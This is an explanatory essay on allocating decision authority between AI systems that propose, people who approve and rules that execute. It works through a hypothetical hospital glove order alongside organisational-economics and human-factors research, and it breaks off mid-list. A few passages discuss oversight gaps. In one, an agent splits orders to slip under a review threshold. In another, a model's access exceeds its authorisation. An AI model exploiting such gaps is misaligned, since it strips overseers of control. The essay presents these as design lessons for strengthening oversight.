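# Dividing decision authority between people, AI systems and automated rules

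## Systems that propose, people who decide and rules that execute

In many organisations, a generative AI system now proposes options, a person accountable for the result chooses one, and ordinary software carries out the choice under fixed rules. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Flowr*, describe a version they tried with a large supermarket chain. Language models draft purchase orders, giving a reason for the choice of supplier in each, and the orders go out only after a supply chain manager approves them.

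A *generative system* is an AI model that produces new options, plans, text or code in response to a request. A *rule-based process* is software that carries out or blocks an action according to fixed, written conditions, without judging the case. In the basic arrangement, the generative system is the *proposer*, a person is the *decider* and the rule-based process is the *executor*. The person holds *decision authority*, which is the recognised right to choose which option goes ahead. *Allocation* is the design choice of which part performs which task and holds which authority.

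The practice of separating proposals from choices is much older than AI. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided decisions in organisations into initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation and monitoring. They observed that the same people typically initiate and implement decisions, so control comes from having somebody else ratify and monitor them. Their concern was incentives, because managers who bear little of the gain or loss from a decision may act against the interests of those who do. With a language model, the concern is closer to error. A model can produce a falsehood or drift from its objective, and Goujon (2026) argues in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* that no single component should be able to turn such an error into an action.

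In Goujon's own design, which is still a proposal, people write and sign the policies beforehand, and a rule-based policy engine then decides each case. So "a human decides" can mean either that a person looked at a particular order or that a person once approved the rule that let it through.

People, AI systems and automated rules each fail in different ways when they work alone. A generative system's wrong answers often read just like right ones. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, sorts faulty replies into six kinds. Software can catch a reply that is in the wrong format or proposes a forbidden action. Catching a reply in the "plausible but wrong" category takes a source to compare it with, a second reader or a person, because software cannot detect the error by inspecting the reply alone.

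People can bring in context that nobody wrote down, but they are slow and get tired. Useful oversight needs deliberate thought, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, and people who see a suggestion before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews can also get worse when requests come too often or under time pressure.

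An automated rule applies consistently, even in cases where it makes no sense, because someone wrote it before those cases arose. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, make this point about decision-support software in general, noting that its designers build it for the regular case while real situations keep producing exceptions that never appear in the input data. Bad inputs are a separate problem. Goujon notes that a policy engine given a false context returns a verdict that is perfectly consistent but false.

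Combining AI systems, people and automated rules helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Rules limit what can happen but don't identify the best option, as Handschuh and colleagues concede about the pattern they call "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". If a poor proposal reads well and stays within the limits, only the attention of the person approving it can stop it.

### Four steps from prediction to execution

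The phrase "the AI decided" usually lumps several steps together. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and attach a different duty to each.

A prediction estimates what is likely, for example that a hospital will use 400 boxes of gloves a week this winter. The model's owner and the organisation that deploys it are responsible for the accuracy of its predictions and, when those predictions concern people, for their fairness.

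A recommendation goes further than a forecast because it names an action, such as ordering 2,400 boxes of gloves. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), following the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, treats prediction as one input to a decision, which also needs a set of possible actions and a judgement about payoffs. A forecast of glove use can't settle whether running out is worse than tying up money in a full storeroom, or how much worse. A recommended quantity depends on some answer to that question, often one that nobody chose deliberately. The people who run the planning system and those who set its objective are answerable for the grounds of the recommendation: which data and instructions it rests on, and whether the documents behind it support it.

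The decision is made when a person adopts a recommendation. That person and whoever gave them the job are responsible for whether they used judgement or accepted the recommendation by reflex, and for whether they could have refused in practice. Execution changes something in the world. The organisation is responsible for whether the executor had permission to act and whether anyone can undo the result.

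The steps can merge. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that if a manager adopts every recommendation without judging it, whoever is answerable for the recommendation is also answerable for the decision.

### One order for gloves

In a hypothetical hospital, a language model proposes supply orders, a supply manager approves them and an ordering system places them. The finance department has written the ordering system's rules, which allow an order only if the supplier is approved, the budget has enough money left and the order is no more than $25,000.

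A person or system first has to notice a problem and turn it into a question. Bellenguez and colleagues call the part of a decision system that does this the *moderator*. They also describe a *generator*, which produces options, and a *decider*. In the hospital, the moderator is a simple stock rule. Gloves have fallen to 900 boxes, below the reorder level of 1,200, so the rule sends a request to the model.

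The model predicts use of 400 boxes a week and aims for eight weeks' supply, or 3,200 boxes. Subtracting the 900 in stock leaves 2,300. The supplier sells pallets of 400 boxes, so the model recommends six pallets, or 2,400 boxes, which cost $19,200 at $8 each. The manager knows that one ward is about to close for building work, which will cut use to about 300 boxes a week. That reduces the number needed to 1,500, so she changes the order to four pallets, or 1,600 boxes, for $12,800.

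| Handover | Information that passes | What happens to authority |
|---|---|---|
| Stock record to model | Stock level, past use, prices, supplier list | None moves; the model may only propose |
| Model to manager | Item, quantity, supplier, price and a short reason | None moves; the manager already holds the right to choose |
| Manager to ordering system | The amended order and a record of her approval | The ordering system gains permission to place this one order |
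| Ordering system's own checks | Pass, block or return to the manager, with the reason | Finance exercises authority through limits it wrote months ago |
| Ordering system to supplier | The order for 1,600 boxes | The hospital commits itself; cancelling may now need the supplier's consent |
| Supplier to stock record, two weeks later | The number of boxes delivered | None moves, but the next forecast starts from this figure |

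The third row is an *approval*, a person's consent to one proposed action or plan before it is carried out. *Agent-Native Applications* describes the steps of a review: the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The fourth row is an *execution gate*, an automated check that lets an action through, blocks it or sends it to a person. The gate would have passed the original order as well, because at $19,200 it was within the limit and no rule mentioned building work.

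Most of the manager's influence depends on the second row. A short reason such as "winter demand, eight weeks' cover" leaves out the assumption that every ward stays open, and she corrected that assumption only because she already knew it was wrong. On paper, the decision was hers whether or not she caught the error. Economists therefore distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome.

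### Approving only the plan, or letting the model order

When a system takes many actions, people cannot review each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this for AI systems that carry out long chains of actions, and recommends placing human decisions at defined points based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

In one variant of the hospital's arrangement, the manager approves only a quarterly plan to keep eight weeks of every consumable in stock, buy from approved suppliers and spend no more than $200,000. The model drafts the individual orders, and the ordering system checks each against the plan and places it. The order for the full 2,400 boxes now goes through, because what the manager knows about the ward can affect an order only if she thought of it when she approved the plan.

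Small errors get through too. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one step. If the model orders large gloves where the wards need medium, the quantity, price and supplier all still look right. Going back to approving every step may not solve this, since, as they also note, a person who sees hundreds of steps may miss the one that matters. The next real chance to catch the mistake comes after the order is placed, perhaps when a nurse opens the box. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) divides the run of such a system into specification, action and inspection phases, with human control before and after the action.

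The other variant lets the model place orders itself. This makes it part of an *AI agent*, a generative system that can act through tools as well as give answers. Bandara and colleagues contrast agents with ordinary use of a language model, in which a person writes the request, reads the reply and takes the next step. An agent does all of this itself. Zhu and Cai describe a range of delegated authority, from recommending actions, to taking reversible actions with approval, to acting directly.

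*Delegation* means handing a task to another party together with some authority to act. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) defines the automation of decisions as delegation, and distinguishes delegating the thinking from delegating the execution. The basic arrangement assigns thinking and execution to separate machines, while an AI agent does both. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the agent both initiates and implements decisions, as a purchasing clerk does and as is usual in human organisations. But control then depends entirely on ratification and monitoring, and the agent was meant to reduce ratification.

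Suppose the manager now sees only orders above $10,000. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a scenario with the same threshold, in which a purchasing agent prepares an order for $45,000 and the system holds it for the supply chain manager to review. The hospital's order for 2,400 boxes would also be held, but two orders for 1,200 boxes on successive days would both pass, because each costs $9,600. The hospital would then have bought the quantity that the manager would have cut, even if no one intended to evade the limit. A cap on the weekly total would catch this, but only if someone had already written that rule.

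It also matters where the limit is enforced. In the $45,000 scenario, the agent itself compares its intended order with the rules and concludes that the order must go to a person. Handschuh and colleagues distinguish writing rules into the model's instructions from keeping them executable outside the model. A limit in the instructions works only if the model applies it correctly, and the model can make the same plausible-sounding mistakes here as in the rest of its output. An ordering system that refuses any unapproved order above $10,000 does not depend on the model's reasoning, though it must still receive the correct amount.

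### Why complex problems strain the split

Dividing work among systems that propose, people who decide and rules that execute is harder when the goal is incomplete, as it nearly always is in practice. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that the people who commission decision software state their needs only partly. In their example, analysts planning delivery routes often look for the shortest distance or time, and much more rarely consider where the driver wants to stop for lunch. Zhu and Cai make the same point about spoken instructions such as "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable.

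When one person does the whole job, that person fills such gaps more or less consistently. If the job is split three ways, the model's output contains a guess, the manager applies her own priorities and the gate enforces whatever limits finance wrote down, and nothing ensures that these agree.

Steps also depend on one another. The glove order uses money and shelf space that next week's syringes will need, so a manager who approves orders one at a time can approve purchases that are each sensible but together make for a bad quarter. Someone else may have the knowledge needed to notice this. Fama and Jensen call an organisation complex when knowledge that is costly to pass on is spread among many people, and knowledge of the ward closure was of this kind. The hospital also has *divided control* over its stock, meaning that two or more parts can each affect the same outcome. The forecast, the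 manager's cut and the finance limit all change how many gloves end up on the shelf.

A shortage may also appear only weeks after the approval, when several more orders have already been placed on the same forecast. Darapaneni and colleagues stress that the consequences of an action return to the system as new data, and this can hide the error. If the wards run short and ration gloves, recorded use falls. The next forecast may then underestimate demand and lead to a smaller order.

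By then it can be hard to establish who should have noticed. *Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Loi and Spielkamp say it consists of responsibility for the action, answerability for the reasons and exposure to sanction. Bellenguez and colleagues warn that dividing responsibility between a tool's designers and its users leaves some cases undefined, with each side believing the other is responsible. The team that set up the hospital's model may assume that managers will correct for closed wards, while a new manager who sees a confident forecast with a reason attached may assume that it already accounts for them.

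## What it means to hold authority over a decision

A supply manager who trusts a model's forecast completely will sign whatever order it proposes. She has the right to choose, but the model determines the order sent to the supplier. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) develops a theory of this split between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions.

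In their model, a principal holds formal authority and a subordinate suggests a project. Neither knows at the start what any project is worth, but each can work to find out. A principal who learns what the projects are worth picks the one she likes best, whatever the subordinate suggested, so she has both formal and real authority. A principal who learns nothing does better to accept the suggestion, because a blind choice might pick a ruinous project, while the subordinate's favourite is worth at least something to her. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

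### A manager who signs every proposal unread

On this account, it can be sensible for a principal to sign a proposal without reading it. Let B be the value of the best project to her, e the chance that the subordinate has found something to propose, and α the share of B that she gets from the subordinate's preferred project. Becoming informed is then worth (1 − αe)B to her. If a proposal always arrives and is worth 90% of the best one, reading it gains her only 10% of B, and she may reasonably use the time for something else. She has more reason to sign unread when she has many subordinates, because attention to each is harder to spare, and when an opportunity is short-lived, because it loses value while she checks it.

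Aghion and Tirole assume that the proposal is better than nothing, and their argument depends on this. A language model's proposal can be worse than nothing, as when it orders gloves in the wrong size. A manager who signs proposals without reading them is therefore relying on an estimate of how often that happens, and signing them doesn't improve that estimate.

It is hard to tell from the records who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the principal overrules the subordinate, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect the principal to reject. If a manager approves every proposal from an AI model, it could mean that she reads none of them, that she reads them all and agrees, or that the developers tuned the model on her past approvals.

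A more direct test is to ask what would have happened to a different proposal. The model proposed six pallets of gloves. If it had proposed seven, for $22,400, the manager, who signs orders without reading them, would have approved it. If it had proposed ten, for $32,000, the finance department's $25,000 limit would have stopped the order. So the model has real authority over small changes, finance has it over large ones, and the manager has none over either. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the general point that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off.

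The manager's formal authority still has some uses. She can start reading the orders whenever she chooses. Aghion and Tirole also note that an uninformed principal can sometimes get information by using her right to refuse. For example, the manager could decline to sign any order that arrives without a list of the wards due to be open, though this would work only if she could verify the list.

The right to reverse an action afterwards is weaker than the right to approve it first. Aghion and Tirole call an arrangement "contingent delegation" if the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the action at a cost. If cancelling a glove order cost the hospital $1,000, the manager would let stand any mistake that cost less than that, even if she noticed it.

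### Giving the final say to a person or to an AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add an AI to this model. The principal is an organisation, the subordinate is a human employee, and the AI does the organisation's research at no cost. The organisation chooses whether the employee or the AI has the final say. The employee and the AI can each discover the following projects, but neither knows at the start which is which.

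| Project | Worth to the organisation | Worth to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's favourite | B | βb |
| The employee's favourite | αB | b |
| A harmful project | A large loss | A large loss |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

The numbers α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and measure how far the two sides' interests agree. In the hospital, the manager's favourite might be an order from a supplier she finds easy to deal with. Events then run in four steps:

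1. The organisation gives the final say to the employee or to the AI.
2. The employee decides how hard to look. Effort e costs her g(e) and gives her a probability e of learning what every project is worth. The AI learns this with probability E, and everyone knows E.
3. Whichever of them lacks the final say reports what it has learned, in a form that the other can verify.
4. The holder of the final say picks a project, or does nothing if neither has learned anything.

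An employee with the final say picks her own favourite if she has learned the values and otherwise accepts any suggestion from the AI, so the organisation's expected benefit is eαB + (1 − e)EB. An AI with the final say picks the organisation's favourite if it has learned the values and otherwise accepts any suggestion from the employee, so the organisation's expected benefit is EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The decision right also affects how hard the employee works to learn the values. If she has the final say, learning them gets her b instead of the Eβb she would get on average by relying on the AI, so she gains (1 − Eβ)b. If the AI has the final say, what she learns matters only when the AI has learned nothing, so she gains (1 − E)b on average. Because β is at most 1, the second gain is never larger than the first, so giving the AI authority never makes her work harder and usually makes her work less.

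Suppose that B = 100, b = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, that the AI learns the values half the time, and that effort e lowers the employee's payoff by e²/2. Her best level of effort then equals her gain from looking. If she has the final say, her effort is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The organisation gets 0.75 × 90 = 67.5 from her choices and 0.25 × 0.5 × 100 = 12.5 from the AI's, for a total of 80. If the AI has the final say, her effort drops to 0.5. The organisation then gets 0.5 × 100 = 50 from the AI's choices and 0.5 × 0.5 × 90 = 22.5 from hers, for a total of 72.5. The organisation is 7.5 worse off with the AI in charge, even though the AI's choice, when it has one, is worth more than hers.

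| AI's chance of learning the values (E) | Effort if the AI decides | Effort if the employee decides | Organisation's pay-off if the AI decides | Organisation's pay-off if the employee decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.00 | – | 90 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 77.6 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 72.5 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 90.9 | 90 |

### Why an organisation might want a worse AI

If the employee decides, the organisation gets 90 without AI, 80 with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 90 again only when the AI succeeds nine times in ten. An organisation whose best available AI had E = 0.5 would gain by weakening it to 0.2 and gain more by switching it off. Putting the AI in charge is best only when E is above about 0.89.

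Athey and colleagues use the term "unreliable AI" for an AI that has the final say but that the organisation deliberately keeps below its technical best. They also describe an "antagonistic AI", which sometimes recommends a project that the employee particularly dislikes. The employee keeps the final say in this case, and she works harder to avoid depending on the AI. In other conditions the organisation wants the best AI it can get, either to replace the employee or, if her effort barely responds to the AI's quality, to assist her.

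The numerical example favours the argument for a worse AI because its cost of effort is low enough that an employee working alone always learns the values. The AI can therefore add little, but it can displace a lot of effort. If effort costs twice as much, she learns the values only half the time on her own, and the organisation gets 45. An AI with E = 0.5 then raises the pay-off to 65 if she decides, and every further improvement in the AI raises it again. The argument for a worse AI therefore depends on people being good at the task when they try, on their effort falling steeply as the AI improves, and on their interests being close to the organisation's.

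The result also depends on what the model leaves out. Athey and colleagues exclude pay to isolate the effect of the decision right, but a bonus for good orders might keep the manager attentive at less cost than a bad AI would. In their basic model, an AI that fails produces no order, so the worst outcome with an inattentive manager is that nothing gets ordered. A language model that fails usually produces an order anyway. That makes attention more valuable, but it also makes deliberate unreliability a strange way to encourage it, because each extra failure may be a wrong order that someone has to catch.

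Experiments do find that people put in less effort when they have good AI help. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and told those with AI help how accurate their AI was. Recruiters whose AI was right 75% of the time spent longer on each application than those whose AI was right 85% of the time, and judged somewhat better. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a score that took the recruiters' confidence into account, not on the number of right answers. Both groups also did better on average than recruiters with no AI, so the results don't support switching the AI off.

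In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), about 1,500 people judged whether statements were true, with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability shown to them. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50–50. Showing them the exact probability was still the best policy for every case they handled, because the information improved their accuracy more than the reduced effort lowered it. Accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest.

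People put in less effort when they work with a good AI, but there is little evidence that deliberately giving them a worse one helps. Dividing authority case by case looks more promising. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends this idea by proposing a policy that keeps adjusting the AI's authority as evidence comes in.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Formal and real authority describe who may decide and who actually does, but not whether that person could decide well or who has to answer for the result. Engineers who design vehicles that a person and an automated system steer together need to settle both of these questions, and they use more terms to do so. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) connect control with ability, authority, responsibility, autonomy and accountability.

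*Ability* means having the skill and resources, including time and tools, to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. *Authority* is what a person or machine is allowed to do, including the right to control something and, separately, the right to change who controls it. For example, the hospital's manager may amend an order, but perhaps only a director may let the model place orders itself. *Control* means actually steering events towards a preferred outcome, so real authority is control over a decision. *Responsibility* is a duty that someone assigns beforehand and others use afterwards to judge what happened.

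In a consistent design, nobody has more authority than they are able to use, or more responsibility than their ability and authority cover. Control goes to a person or machine with enough ability and authority. Whoever has more control carries more of the responsibility, but if that is a machine, the people behind it carry the responsibility instead. Each pair of these can be mismatched in a different way.

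| Pair | How it comes apart | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and authority | Someone may decide but lacks the time or knowledge to do it well | The manager has an hour to approve 200 orders, or 18 seconds for each |
| Ability and control | Whatever steers the outcome cannot do it well | The model's quantities go through unchanged, though it never learns about ward closures |
| Ability and responsibility | Someone must answer for an error they could not have detected | The manager answers for the wrong glove size, though her screen shows only item and price |
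| Authority and control | Something can act without the right to act | The model may only propose, but its password also lets it place orders |
| Authority and responsibility | Someone must answer for a decision they had no right to alter | The manager answers for a shortage that finance's spending limit caused |
| Control and responsibility | Whoever shapes the outcome answers for nothing | The team that set the eight-week target never has to explain the surplus |

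The mismatch between authority and control is easy to miss in written rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation, so an assessment has to cover what the system can cause as well as what it is permitted to do. In the hospital, telling the model not to place orders doesn't disable the password it could use to place them.

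Being able to make a decision also doesn't give someone the authority to make it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) warns against equating delegated authority with autonomy. An AI agent may be able to work unaided for hours and still have no right to commit the hospital to anything. Similarly, a nurse who knows that the wards need medium gloves is better able than the manager to choose the size, but her knowledge is wasted if she has no way to correct the order.

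Designers sometimes knowingly accept a mismatch between ability and authority. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, let the automation take over emergency braking because a driver's reactions may be too slow. The engineers still let the driver override the braking, even though the driver was less able than the automation at that moment, because the law at the time required it.

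### A reviewer who can approve a result but not change it

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) classifies generative systems by how often people can intervene and how much of the system's reasoning they can see. It pairs each of the four resulting patterns with five human roles, such as the operator who steers the system and the auditor who checks it afterwards, and names a likely problem for each pairing. For example, a reviewer working with a system that offers little chance to intervene and little visible reasoning "formally approves automation results they have no authority to modify".

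Mao and colleagues call this an "accountability gap". The term is also used more broadly for a harm that no one is both obliged and able to answer for. In this case someone is plainly obliged to answer, but she may not be able to.

Their worked example is a law firm where an AI system proposes changes to contracts and a paralegal reviews them before they go to a senior lawyer. The paralegal can modify the proposals but lacks the ability to trace them to a legal rule or precedent. This seems closer to another entry in their table, the "informational gap" of a reviewer who must approve opaque results without enough explanation. Their remedies fit this problem: source references, confidence indicators, short summaries of the reasoning, and logs that the senior lawyer audits.

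None of these remedies would help a reviewer who understands the proposal perfectly but cannot change it. They may not be enough for the paralegal either, since *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) reports that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. The paper sets more demanding conditions for a substantive approval, under which the person must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate a recommendation.

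Suppose the hospital's approval screen has only "approve" and "reject" buttons. The manager knows about the ward closure and wants 1,600 boxes, but the order in front of her is for 2,400. With 900 boxes in stock and use about to fall to 300 a week, the hospital has three weeks' supply, and delivery takes two. If she can reject the order with a reason and get a corrected one from the model the same afternoon, she loses only a few hours and has most of the control she needs. If a new proposal takes more than a week, rejecting the order risks leaving the wards without gloves, so she will probably approve it, and the hospital will spend $6,400 on 800 boxes it doesn't need yet.

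This case falls outside Aghion and Tirole's account, in which a principal who knows what the projects are worth picks the best one. The manager knows which order is best but cannot pick it. She has only a veto, which is only as valuable as the outcome that follows from using it. If the screen had no "reject" button, her approval would merely acknowledge the order.

Mao and colleagues worked out their table by reasoning about roles and systems. They then tested whether the method helped 24 people, mostly students, write better requirements, so their study doesn't show how common such reviewers are. But the consistency rule still makes the manager responsible for approving an order that she ought to have refused, given the consequences of refusing. The people who decided that she could not edit the quantity are responsible for the extra 800 boxes, unless they add a field where she can edit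 it.

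## Assigning tasks by ability, risk and reversibility

Engineers call the division of tasks between people and machines *function allocation*. Research on it began in 1951, when a group of psychologists led by Paul Fitts advised on the future of air traffic control and listed what people and machines each do better.

According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force precisely, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

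Fitts's group compared people with the machines of 1951 and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. The list also treats machines as a single category, while the hospital uses two kinds that have little in common. The hospital's ordering system fits the 1951 description of machines well because it applies fixed rules quickly and repeatedly. The language model improvises, recalls facts and generalises from examples, all of which the list assigned to people.

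*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers automate, not as a guide to engineering decisions. The list explains a good deal, since designers have mostly automated routine work and left diagnosis and planning to people. But a theory of what others have automated gives a hospital little help in deciding what it should automate. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list".

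### Ten levels of automation

A person and a machine can also share a task. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the task once the person hands it over | Everything up to that point |
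| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Choosing one |
| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one | Choosing, with no need to follow the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Carrying it out or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | Stopping it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and reports what it did | Reading the report |
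| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it decides to | Reading any report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and whether to report it | Reading any report |

The hospital's basic arrangement is at level 5, except that the manager can also change the quantity. Moving up just one level, to level 6, would mean that all orders go out while she is away instead of waiting for her to return.

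Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, assign a separate level of automation to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the hospital, software reads the stock record, the model makes the forecast, the manager chooses the quantity and the ordering system places the order. A single level for the whole process would hide that a person takes part in only one stage, and that most of what the manager knows about the order comes from the two automated stages before it.

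Parasuraman and colleagues choose a level for each stage by first considering the effects on the person, such as workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. In a report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, Johnson objects that they apply these criteria only as rules of thumb, without analysing a particular job in detail. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning describe a frustrating gap between what such models predict and how operators of complex systems behave. The levels are useful for describing an arrangement, but there is less reason to trust them to predict how well it will work.

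### The tasks left over for people

*Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* points out that most allocation methods compare the abilities of people and machines one at a time. In practice this often becomes *leftover allocation*, in which designers automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how this leaves operators in industrial plants with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not think how to automate, and with little support for doing them.

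Two of those tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Taking over is even harder, because it requires skills that the operator no longer practises, at a moment when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in during an emergency has no time for this. Bainbridge concludes that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult.

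Automation can also add work. Johnson cites a survey of airline pilots in which more than half agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload. They had less to do by hand, but they had to reprogram the flight computer, often during the descent, when they were already busy.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the approach of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Such lists are based on the assumption that a machine can replace a person at one task without changing the others. They argue that automation changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so designers should ask how people and machines can get along together.

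The hospital could easily run into this problem. Suppose that, before the hospital used the model, the manager worked out each order by phoning the wards, and that this was how she heard about closures. Once the model drafts the orders, she has no reason to phone. She still has to catch orders that ignore a closure, but she has lost her way of finding out about closures. Comparing her forecasts with the model's would not have revealed this, because the phone calls looked like a slow way of forecasting.

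De Winter and Dodou reply that theories about teamwork between people and machines don't settle whether to automate a given function, and are hard to test. They add that the 1951 report warned that pilots might lose manual skill by relying on the autopilot, and urged great caution in assuming that people could take over from a machine that broke down. Somebody still has to decide whether the model or the manager sets the quantity of gloves, and asking how they can work together doesn't answer that. But Dekker and Woods are right that people's abilities after automation may differ from those a designer measured beforehand.

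Designers can resist leftover allocation by not automating a task just because they can. *Function Allocation* (2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, starts with two questions: whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either is no, designers need to divide the work between people and machines. Even a task that a machine could do alone can therefore be divided, unless there is a reason a machine must do it.

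### Checking the whole job

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, help designers account for the work that automation creates. They distinguish *taskwork*, the activities needed to reach the goal, from *teamwork*, the coordination needed when several people or machines share the taskwork. In the hospital, forecasting glove use is taskwork, while explaining to the model why an order was wrong is teamwork. Each person or machine must be able to perform each function it is assigned, and must also be able to handle all of them together, including the teamwork. A manager who can judge any single order may still fail the second requirement if given only an hour to approve 200.

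Feigh and Pritchett recommend settling the allocation early in design, before anyone builds the technology and the screens. But they warn that many problems appear only in detailed simulations or in real operation. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) therefore develops measures for eight kinds of problem.

| What the measure covers | How the problem might appear in the hospital |
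|---|---|
| Workload | All the week's orders arrive on Monday morning |
| Stability of the work environment | The model revises its forecasts so often that the manager cannot plan |
| Mismatch between responsibility and authority | She answers for a quantity that she cannot edit |
| Incoherent allocation | She checks the size of gloves, the price of syringes and the supplier of gowns, because the software happens not to |
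| Interruptive automation | Every query stops her other work, however small it is |
| Limits of the automation | She has to notice when a ward closure makes the forecast invalid |
| Limits on human adaptation | During an outbreak, the software still demands a full written reason for every change |
| Mission performance | The wards run out of gloves |

Pritchett and colleagues tried the measures on a simulated airliner descent. They warn that improving one measure may worsen another, so designers need to look at them all together. For example, if the hospital's software held its queries until four o'clock, the manager would have fewer interruptions but a heavier workload at the end of the day, and urgent orders would wait.

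### Sending each case to whoever should handle it

A model may be better than a person at some cases of a task and worse at others. *Learning to defer* is a machine-learning method that assigns each case separately. The system uses past cases to estimate its own expected loss on a new one, which is the chance of each possible error multiplied by its cost. It also estimates the expected loss of the person it could ask. If x is the information available about the case and c is the cost of asking, the system sends the case to the person when

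L_AI(x) > L_person(x) + c

Suppose cases come in two equally common types, A and B. The AI errs on 10% of type A and 30% of type B, while a person errs on 20% of both. Either one working alone errs on 20% of all cases. If asking the person has no downside and the AI always recognises the type, it keeps type A and sends type B to the person. The error rate is then 10% on half the cases and 20% on the other half, for an average of 15%.

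The error rate improves only if the system can tell the types of case apart. If it assigns cases at random, the person and the AI each still err on an average of 20% of the cases they handle, so the overall error rate stays at 20%. If it recognises the type with probability q, the overall error rate is 25 − 10q per cent. The rate falls to 17% if the system is right about the type 80% of the time, but exceeds that of the AI or the person alone if it is right less than half the time.

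Whether to ask a person also depends on what asking costs. If each error costs $100, the AI's expected loss on a type B case is $30 and the person's is $20, so asking is worthwhile only if it costs less than $10. If the system recognises the type 80% of the time, some of the cases it sends to the person are type A, and that limit falls to $6.

To decide which cases to hand over, the system needs to estimate the person's chance of error as well as its own. Suppose there were a third type of case on which the AI erred 40% of the time and the person 50%. A system that handed over every doubtful case would send these to the person and make the results worse. Estimating the person's chance of error requires records of people's judgements on similar cases, and those records go out of date if the AI handles a type alone for years.

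Dekker and Woods's objection also applies here. The person's 20% error rate was measured when she handled both types. After the change she sees only type B, perhaps all day. If her error rate on these cases rises to 25%, the overall rate is 17.5%. If it rises to 30%, the arrangement is no better than having the AI handle every case, even though the designers measured everyone's ability correctly.

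### Why ability is not enough

An order for pens and an order for a scarce drug might be equally easy to get right, but few hospitals would handle them in the same way. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, list eleven features of a task that should affect who receives it and under what supervision. They include complexity, duration and cost, but four others matter most for dividing authority:

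- *Verifiability* is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result. A mathematical proof is highly verifiable, and open-ended research is not.
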